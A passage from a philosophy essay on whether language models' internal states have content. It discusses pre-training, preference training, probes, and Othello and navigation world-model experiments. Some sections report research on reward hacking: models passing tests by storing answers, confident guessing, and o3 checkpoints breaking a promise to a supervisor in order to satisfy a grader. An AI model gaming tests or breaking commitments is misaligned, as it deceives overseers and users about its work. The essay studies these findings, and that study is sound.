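One might instead look for goals in a model's current behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether the outputs of language models are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. This question matters most for a dispositional account, which requires desires or something like them. Teleosemantics can explain content without desires, as it does for the frog.

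They don't think being limited to text is a serious obstacle, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. As evidence that models can plan, they cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT running GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it demanded less as responder if it had already played the proposer.

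Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The evidence is weak, because a system without steady goals would also be expected to change its behaviour when the preceding text changes. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

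They offer two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that what the model says may differ from what it believes.

The second reply could preserve the model's goals but not the contents of its states. If a state serves only to please users, its success condition is that the answer pleases them, much as the kimu's state might mean "no snorf this way" because it has only one use. The first reply is better because one belief can serve many desires, so it needn't matter if a model has different goals in different conversations. It matters more if a state about death caps leads to a warning when the user writes "mushroom" but has no effect when the user writes "toadstool", because the state would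 then produce no consistent response whose success could fix its content.

The 2026 version of the paper adds evidence from coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps. These agents break a task into parts, often write out a plan, and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behaviour as involving beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. But they see three complications. The goals come from the user's instructions, each session begins with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may reflect a patchwork of dispositions from different stages of training and different instructions. They conclude that the question remains open.

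The first complication isn't very serious, because employees also get goals from other people and can have real beliefs while pursuing them. The second depends on the product, since some systems add a memory to the model, and even a person with amnesia can have beliefs for an afternoon. The patchwork matters most because it leaves unclear which outcomes count as failures. An agent that keeps revising a program until it passes the tests has a reasonably clear goal, at least for that session. This supports content about the program and its tests, but it would give little support to the content of a remark about galaxies that the same agent made along the way.

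### The objection from linguistic adequacy

Cojocariu's objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023) also rests on language models' apparent lack of contents that serve a practical need. He accepts that training involves genuine selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog is shaped by the same world that its states represent, whereas a language model only has to produce adequate language. According to Cojocariu, teleosemantics is credible because of how it applies to animals like frogs, and it loses that credibility when applied to language models.

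He describes three things that occur together in the frog but not in the model. The frog's selection takes place in the world, its own needs set the standard of success, and the benefit is survival. Selection of the model takes place in text, by a standard that comes from human raters, and the benefit is better text. Teleosemantics requires the three to occur together, but nobody had to state this because in animals they always do.

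Cojocariu anticipates the reply that raters reward factual accuracy. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. He therefore holds that the rater's connection to the world is not passed on to the model.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means somewhere without breathable air. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it learns from the settlers' own writing. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world, not the world itself.

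The Mars example is less damaging than it looks. A frog that snapped at drifting dust on Mars would be using a detector that evolved on Earth, and on Papineau's theory its state would still misrepresent the dust as an insect. The theory is meant to allow such errors. A system that can't adapt to new surroundings isn't learning, but its states can still have content.

The standard of success can also come from something other than the system's own needs. A sniffer dog that sits when it smells explosives has no use for them. It wants the ball that its handler gives it, and the handler's purposes determine when it gets one. The dog's state still seems to be about explosives, or at least their smell, because the handler rewards it only when they are present. Requiring a contribution to survival is also too strict. If people acquired the concept of a toothpick through learning, that process did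 not depend on people without the concept dying.

Cojocariu's remaining claim is that selection takes place in text. The dog smells the explosives, whereas a model only reads about death caps. But Luke has only read about Peano. Cojocariu could answer that Luke learned many other words by dealing with the things they stand for. This is the strongest part of his case, because it returns to the practical core. The best reply is that a model's rewards can depend on more than how its text reads. For example, when post-training rewards programs for running correctly, a program that only looks right earns no reward. Cojocariu's objection is therefore strong against pre-training and against ratings based only on the raters' opinions, but weaker where the reward depends on a fact that has been checked.

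### An unreachable galaxy and a new word

The dispositional and historical criteria fail in different cases. Suppose an astronomer guesses that a galaxy too far away ever to affect her has a trillion stars. Nothing she could do would succeed or fail because of the number of stars there today, so the dispositional criterion, which depends on the success of possible actions, has no basis for assigning content to her guess. The historical criterion can appeal to the roles that "galaxy", "star" and "trillion" have played in other thoughts. If a model makes the same guess, the historical criterion assigns it the same content only if training gave the model's corresponding states roles that depended on more than text.

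New words are instead a problem for the historical criterion. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that a "blick" is any file that nobody has opened for a year, and asks it to delete all the blicks. If the agent does this reliably, its present success is easy to define, since it deletes all the files that nobody has opened for a year and no others. But training never selected a state for blicks. A defender of the historical criterion has to say that the state has a derived function, which comes from a general ability to pick up new words. If training favoured that ability only because it helped to continue documents that define their terms, the derived function concerns how such documents continue, even when the agent is deleting the right files.

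## What training selects for: likely text, approved text or true text

A coding agent may delete the right files because training rewarded it either for deleting files or for continuing documents about files. On a historical account, what its states represent depends on which one training rewarded. The loss formula alone isn't enough to determine what they represent, because several properties of a state could explain why it lowered the loss.

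The fullest case that training selects some states for tracking the world comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière. In the final version of their paper, which came out in February 2026, a state is about something outside language if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing, through a suitable chain of causes.
2. It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

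### Uranium at second hand

Most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models are in a similar position. People who work with uranium write about it, others repeat what they wrote, and this text shapes the model, adding it to the chain that leads back to uranium. The form of language also carries information about the world. Speakers tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", so word order holds some information about time.

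Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that any reference a model has must be derivative and must come through language. It is derivative because people's dealings with Paris, for example, left patterns in language, which training turned into patterns of numbers. This is compatible with interpreter-independent content, since it doesn't require anyone to read the model's states as being about Paris. A schoolchild's thoughts about uranium derive from other people's dealings with it in much the same way. But the child has dealt directly with many other things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière grant in their 2026 blog post that a model's complete dependence on go-betweens is a substantial difference.

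*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital. As a point about causes, this proves too much, because it would also imply that a child with an atlas learns only that the atlas labels Paris as the capital. The objection works better against the second condition, because although Paris may well be among the causes of the text, training could have rewarded the model simply for matching what people say.

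### A hundred capitals in fifty phrasings

A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on tokens, so the second condition requires an ultimate function. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that pre-training alone can sometimes provide one.

They argue that keeping track of situations takes less room than memorising descriptions, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose a body of text names the capitals of 100 countries, each in the same 50 phrasings. Memorising every sentence takes 5,000 entries, while storing the 100 pairs of country and capital plus the 50 phrasings takes 150. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by Delétang and colleagues showing that minimising the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. Training should therefore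 favour states that track whatever generated the text.

But the texts depend on both the capitals themselves and the writers' beliefs about them. If every writer thought that Australia's capital was Sydney, the economical store would contain Sydney. When writers disagree, a model minimises its average loss by matching the proportions in their texts. Suppose that 90% of the texts say "Canberra" and 10% say "Sydney", with no earlier clue to which name will appear. A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is surer of the truth but has a higher average loss, about 0.47.

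Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument probably works only in limited domains. Their clearest example is a small model trained on the moves of Othello games. These transcripts contain no errors about the board, whereas ordinary text includes the mistakes of its writers, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model could acquire world-involving functions within a single prompt. They cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave models a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes, then asked for the code of another colour. They hold that the right answer depends on the colours, and they point to evidence that models run something like a small learning algorithm over the examples in a prompt. This is the weakest part of their case, because such an algorithm, if it exists, corrects the model's states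 only towards the pairs in the prompt. No process checks the new answer against a colour or preserves the states that got it right.

### Errors from error-free text

A pre-trained model's falsehoods need not come from falsehoods in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained model should produce errors even if that text contained none.

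Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pre-training. The ratio is also small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a model can't tell right dates from wrong ones for people whose birthdays the text leaves out, so it will write wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear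 exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can give a wrong birthday without failing at prediction. If it has no information about when someone was born, it minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over the year. If software then samples a date from that distribution, the date will be wrong 364 times in 365, even though the model has done what pre-training favoured. Counting the date as a misrepresentation requires a standard that depends on when the person was born, and pre-training doesn't seem to provide one here.

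### What a preference contains

Post-training is a more promising source of such a standard. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains, people rank several outputs, and developers combine the rankings if more than one person ranked the same outputs. A second model then learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that this second model scores highly.

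Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the last two steps and trains the language model on the preferences themselves. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The terms are:

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y after prompt x.
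- π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, from before this training, gives to the same answer.
- β is a positive number that sets how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. If β is large, a small shift is enough to bring the loss down.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and the copy are the same, so both logarithms inside the brackets are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Let β be 0.1. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. If it does the reverse, the loss rises to about 0.76. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

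This formula, like the one for pre-training, has no term for truth. The world can affect the result only through someone's choice of which answer to label y₊.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is enough. In their simplified case, the judges assess answers only for truth, so training makes the more truthful answers more likely relative to the alternatives. Training therefore selects states that help produce those answers, and a state can help by carrying information about the world. States that help in this way acquire the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they lead to a false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to judges who reward helpful or harmless answers, because whether advice helps or harms someone also depends on more than words. They regard factual accuracy as the clearest case.

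### Judges who are right 950 times in 1,000

The argument goes from what the judges prefer to what is true, and judges can be wrong. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers and always prefer the answer they believe, and their beliefs match the truth in 950 of the pairs. A state in the model that tracks the judges' beliefs will lead to the preferred answer in all 1,000 pairs, while one that tracks the truth will do so in 950.

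Papineau's explanation of the vervets' false alarms doesn't work for the other 50 pairs. On his account, the eagle call means "eagle" even if most of the calls are false, because only the true ones explain why vervets still look up. But looking up at a cloud brought the vervets no benefit, whereas a false answer that the judges believe brings the model the same reward as a true one. The judges' beliefs explain the reward in all 1,000 pairs, and the truth matters only when it affects those beliefs.

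*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes a similar position, that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs. It reaches this conclusion by arguing that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history. Cojocariu similarly complains that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the raters. The ICML paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, and can even understand, without having states directed at it, so it doesn't conclude that models are incompetent.

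One difficulty with the argument from 1,000 and 950 is that it would also apply to sniffer dogs. During training, a handler rewards the dog according to where he believes the explosives are, and he is occasionally wrong. The rewards therefore match the handler's beliefs better than they match the actual locations of the explosives, but nobody concludes that the dog's state represents what the handler believes. The obvious reason is that the dog can smell explosives but can't detect beliefs, unless the handler gives something away. That reason applies less well to a language model, because its training text is full of evidence about what people believe. So the comparison shows that fitting more of the rewards isn't enough to determine what a state represents, but it doesn't show that a model's states are about the facts.

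The kind of mistake the judges make also matters. Suppose that 30 of the 50 mistakes come from misconceptions that nearly everybody shares, and 20 are individual mistakes. A model can learn a shared misconception, but it can't predict when one judge will get confused. On a new batch of 1,000 pairs with the same mixture of mistakes, a state that tracked the common view would match the labels 980 times, and one that tracked the truth would match them 950 times. If several judges rate each pair and the majority decides, the individual mistakes mostly disappear, and the scores rise to about 1,000 and 970. Adding judges therefore brings the labels closer to the truth, but it leaves in place the errors that a model could learn to copy.

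The best argument for truth starts from the other 950 pairs. The judges' beliefs about rivers, kings and medicines have little in common except that most of them are true. A model that predicts these beliefs efficiently might do it in two stages, with one state for the fact and another for people's misconceptions about it. The clerk who registered both the patient's shingles and the doctor's habit of writing "eczema" worked this way. The first state would make the same contribution whether or not the judges were right, so the fact would be a good candidate for its content. If the model has only one state, for what people will accept, the ICML paper's conclusion is better. The loss formula is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

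### Whether so small a change can matter

Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that fine-tuning is too marginal to decide whether a model has content. This objection would apply even if the judges never made a mistake. One reply is that abilities and content are separate matters. Fine-tuning is also less marginal than it was. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that it has become increasingly central to what models can do, and developers keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning.

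Another worry about fine-tuning remains. Direct preference optimisation keeps a model close to its starting point, so most of the states that produce a true answer probably existed before fine-tuning. Suppose a state already led the pre-trained model to answer "Canberra" nine times in ten, and preference training raises this to 99 times in 100. It isn't obvious whether the training selected the state for tracking Australia's capital or only strengthened the influence of a state that tracks text.

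Biological traits can also acquire second functions. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. A state in a model could acquire a second function in the same way, but only if training would have weakened it for leading to false answers. This condition may hold for subjects the judges asked about, and for other subjects that rely on the same states. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains in which training stressed accuracy. A model could then have states about common medicines alongside states that only track what texts say about minor rivers, and it might describe both in equally confident prose.

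### When a program sets the reward

Developers increasingly use programs instead of people to judge a model's output where possible. For code, tests run the model's program and compare its results with the expected ones. For mathematics, a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and the feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. The claim that access comes only through people is too strong when rewards are checkable. People write the tests, but whether a program passes an existing test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program that crashes earns the model no reward, even if everyone who read it thought it would work. The table compares the four sources of reward.

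| What sets the reward | What every reward has in common | When it comes apart from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The next token of a text | The text goes on that way | The writer is mistaken |
| Judges | The judges prefer the answer | The judges are mistaken |
| Software tests | The program passes these tests | The program fails on inputs the tests leave out |
| A proof checker | The checker accepts the proof | The checker has a bug, or the formal statement doesn't match the question |

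The gap in the third row, between passing the tests and working correctly, can be wide. Suppose a program that should sort any list of numbers is checked with ten tests. A program that sorts lists will pass them, but so will one that recognises the ten lists and prints stored answers. If the model can learn what the tests contain, it can learn to write programs that pass without working, just as it can learn to repeat a misconception that all the judges share. If the developers hide the tests and keep changing them, stored answers no longer help, and a state that helps the model to pass will usually be one that tracks what the program does.

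When a proof checker gives the reward, the gap between rewarded text and true text nearly closes. A valid proof earns the reward even if nobody has ever written anything like it and every mathematician expected the theorem to be false. This is the clearest case in which training selects neither for likely text nor for approved text. A sceptic can reply that the checker processes only strings of symbols, so the function still isn't world-involving. The objection is partly right, because logical consequence is independent of facts about rashes or rivers, as well as of which strings are common or popular. Philosophers of mathematics have long disputed whether a proof about prime numbers concerns anything beyond its symbols.

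A reward can therefore be largely independent of human opinion yet have little contact with the world, or the reverse. Proof checkers provide the firmest standard of error but the least contact with the world. A doctor who examines the rash before rating the diagnosis provides more contact, but the standard then depends on the doctor's judgement. Software tests fall somewhere in between, because whether a program deletes a file is a physical fact about a computer.

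### Rewards for guessing

These arguments concern what various rewards could select for. There is also some evidence of what they actually select for, and it reflects less well on the developers.

Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such answers persist after post-training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that human feedback tends to reward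 confident answers whether or not they are correct.

If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores none, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the people who run the main tests to change the scoring along these lines, so that it no longer penalises a model for expressing uncertainty.

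This sort of grading still selects for truth, because a guess earns its point only if it is true. It doesn't select for a match between how sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. Similarly, a student who bluffs in a history exam still writes sentences about Napoleon, and the examiner marks them wrong because of what Napoleon did. Grading by right and wrong answers may therefore make a model unreliable while giving its states contents that depend on the facts. The preference for confidence is more damaging to the case for such contents, because a confident falsehood can earn a judge's approval just as a confident truth can.

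Kalai and colleagues also report that preference training, including direct preference optimisation, makes models produce fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is some evidence against the view that post-trained models still only track likely text, since a model that did so would be expected to keep repeating common misconceptions. The training could have selected either for truth or for the opinions of judges who happened to know that these claims were false.

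### Honesty or the grader

A more direct test separates what a grader rewards from what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran it on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

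Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader that scores the model rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that couldn't be finished without a certain editing tool, which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use. They counted how often the model broke its promise.

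| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar pattern with harmless matters of style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model's choices increasingly favoured the grader over users, leadership and an imaginary European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the others. They also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. When the documents reversed the grader's preference on one point of style, choices shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version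 trained to cheat.

The results cover a narrow range of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured the grader. But the experiment is unusually relevant to a historical account. Most experiments on models show only present dispositions, while this one compares checkpoints from one run and shows a disposition growing as the model was trained on a known reward. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to do what the grader rewards.

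These results seem to favour approved text over true text as an account of the model's ends, if it has any, but they don't settle what its states represent. A pupil who cares only about pleasing the examiner still needs to know who was king before John, as long as the examiner knows. Likewise, a model that aims only to pass the tests still needs states that track what its program does. Nor do the results support the sceptical view that a model's contents are only ever about words. A state that guides the model towards whatever the grader rewards works only if the grader does reward it, and the grader is not a piece of text.

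The invented documents are also relevant to pre-training, because the copies learned from them by predicting the next token and nobody rewarded the copies afterwards for acting on them. What the copies learned still changed which tool they used and how they wrote their code. Pietroski's kimu had a state with only one use, so it was natural to read the state's content off that use. In the copies, a state that arose from predicting documents about graders also guided behaviour unrelated to predicting documents. On a historical account, the state's function in the new task would have to come from the earlier reinforcement learning, which favoured using such information to get a reward, so that function would concern the grader rather than the wording of the documents.

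### Use instead of training

If training can select for the wrong thing, one might look elsewhere for the standard of success. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes replacing functions that come from training with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, and each part has the function of making whatever contribution it makes to that, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and it lasted because of minerals they didn't know were there. According to the proposal, those minerals still had the function of forming fracture-resistant structures.

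On this account, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions is supposed to answer correctly, even if its training rewarded confident bluffing, so an invented birthday is a failure. This standard suits researchers who look inside models to find out why they fail at the jobs people give them. But it comes from people's purposes, as a fuel gauge's does, so it can't give a model interpreter-independent content. Even the Swamp LLM, whose weights are an accident, would have content once somebody used it for a task. And if the proposal replaces history altogether, we can no longer use it to explain that a flattering answer did exactly what training selected it to do, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

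Real models may also have states that fit none of the three descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because they track features that matter for prediction or reward but have no counterpart among human concepts. For example, if judges check only the claims that are easy to look up and let the others pass, training might produce a state that occurs for any claim that would survive such a check. This state would group a well-known date with an invented detail about an obscure battle, and its success would be explained by the claims surviving the check, not by their being true or by anyone believing them.

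## Whether states inside models track the world and are used for it

Training could give a model a state that tracks a fact, a state that tracks what people will accept about it, or a state that tracks something with no ordinary name, and the model's answers might look the same in each case. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) describes two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it links slamming with doors and the other because it links Benny with doors. Finding out which link produced the word requires trying other prompts or examining the model's internal states.

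### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a model represents some property of the input:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

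Harding offers these as building blocks for different theories, not as a definition. They fit Papineau's schema: the layers that lead up to the pattern would be the producer.

The usual test for information is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property off a model's internal activity. Researchers might record the activity for thousands of sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the labels. They then test it on new sentences. A good score puts a lower limit on the information in the activity:

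information ≥ H − L

Here H is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activity, and L is the probe's average loss. If half the subjects are singular, H is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares this to smoke, which carries information about fire even if nobody notices it. The same can be true of activity in a network.

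To test whether a model uses the information in its activity, researchers have to intervene by changing the activity and watching the output. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention probably disturbed something else. One pattern of activity can carry information about many properties, so Harding also wants researchers to check that probes for other properties still give roughly the same readings after the intervention.

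A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the state suspected of it. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state's activity until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the suspicion.

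*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the misrepresentation criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties every representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. A teleosemanticist can't give up the possibility of error, but the objection about tasks is a good one. A correction is an improvement only relative to some task, and Harding stipulates the task to set the grounding problem aside. In a text by someone who thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, shifting a state from "Sydney" to "Canberra" would improve the output if the task is to tell the truth, but make it worse if the task is to predict the text.

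### The board behind the moves

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The transcripts listed only the squares where players had moved. The model had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and was not told that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were neighbours.

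After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. It hadn't just memorised games. When Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the seventh layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in an untrained one. The error rate of simpler linear probes never fell below 20%, partly because they were trained to detect the wrong property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes the board linearly, but as "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player who moves next. The linear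 probes' high error rate therefore didn't show that the information was missing.

To test whether the model used this activity to predict moves, Li and colleagues adjusted it until the probe's output was a board with one square changed, for example from white to black. They then counted the model's errors, which were predicted moves that were illegal on the altered board and legal moves that it left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors on 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment, and 0.06 on 1,000 positions that could never arise, compared with 2.59. The researchers had to adjust several layers in a row because the next layer sometimes changed the square back.

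*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which means matching a network's features to the board without labelled examples.

Othello-GPT does well on all three of Harding's criteria. Its internal states carry information about the board, the model uses that information, and altering those states leads it to pick moves that are illegal in the actual game. But the board is an odd example of something in the world. A program generated the random games, so there were never any discs, and the list of moves determines the board. A sceptic could call the position a complicated property of the text, like the number of words in a sentence. Since a transcript of legal moves always matches its own board, the experiment can't separate tracking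 the facts from tracking the text. It does show that training a model to predict tokens can produce states that carry information about something no token mentions.

*MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules of the game, so the same moves can lead to different positions. An internal state that tracked the position would have to reflect both the moves and the rules in force. Ordinary language is more like this than like a game with fixed rules, because the same sentence can come from quite different situations.

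### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting well is weak evidence that a model tracks what produces its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if the column has space. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

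Their main experiment used Manhattan, which they treated as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained some models on the shortest routes, some on nearly shortest ones, and some on random ones. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Besides the usual tests, they took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

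| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Agreement after two routes to one place (1 is perfect) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Even the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the best model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

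The model's failures after detours aren't much of a problem for teleosemantics on their own. A model trained only on efficient routes is outside its training conditions after a few random turns, like a frog on Mars, and its states could have content even if they no longer lead to success. The disagreement between routes is more of a problem. If a state meant only that the taxi was at a certain corner, later layers should treat it the same way however the taxi got there. They often don't, so they probably respond to more than the location the probe decodes.

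The model trained on random routes did best, and the original Othello models showed the same pattern. The Othello model trained on random games passed these tests and the one trained on championship games did badly, though the two had looked similar on older tests. Random routes and games put a model in many situations that efficient routes and championship games never reach, so a shortcut is less likely to keep working.

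Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a theorem that makes this more exact. Let W be the situation behind a text, C the text so far, Y the next token and X the model's internal code for the situation. The lowest average loss that the code allows is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if one knew the situation. The second is the uncertainty added by giving the same code to situations that require different next-token predictions. This second term is zero exactly when the code merges only situations that no training context distinguishes.

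For example, suppose patients have shingles or eczema equally often, and in one context out of 100 the next word in their records reveals which. In those contexts, a code that merges the two conditions can at best give each condition's word a probability of 50%. This adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the prediction loss there, but only about 0.007 on average. According to Dalla Riva, a preference for simple codes first removes distinctions that improve prediction this little. More varied material makes more distinctions necessary. In a calculation with translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, where the "situations" were languages, the number of groups that the code had to keep apart rose from one to five as the material expanded.

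The theorem describes the best possible code, which real training may not find. The situation, as the theorem defines it, also includes people's beliefs. The theorem can therefore show that a model needs different codes for two cases in which people write different things about Australia's capital, but it can't show whether those codes are about the capital or about what people write.

### What Kepler didn't need

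Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later asked, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has discovered Newton's laws. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

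The predicted forces were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the orbit model had no state for force that it could use for new tasks, but much weaker evidence that it had no states for the planets' positions. Kepler predicted where Mars would be without a law of gravitation, and he was still thinking about Mars. On a teleosemantic account, training that rewards only correct predictions of position may well produce states that represent positions and none that represent force.

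Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They fine-tuned models to report the whole board, and the reported boards often contained mistakes but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. The models seemed to recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves could come next. This raises the same dispute as the frog, since a state that leads to legal moves might represent the position or only which moves are legal. One reason to think it represents the position is that a disc that makes no difference to this move may decide whether a later one is legal. But the test suggests that a probe can find more detail about the board than a model will carry over to a new task.

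### A grid of fruit

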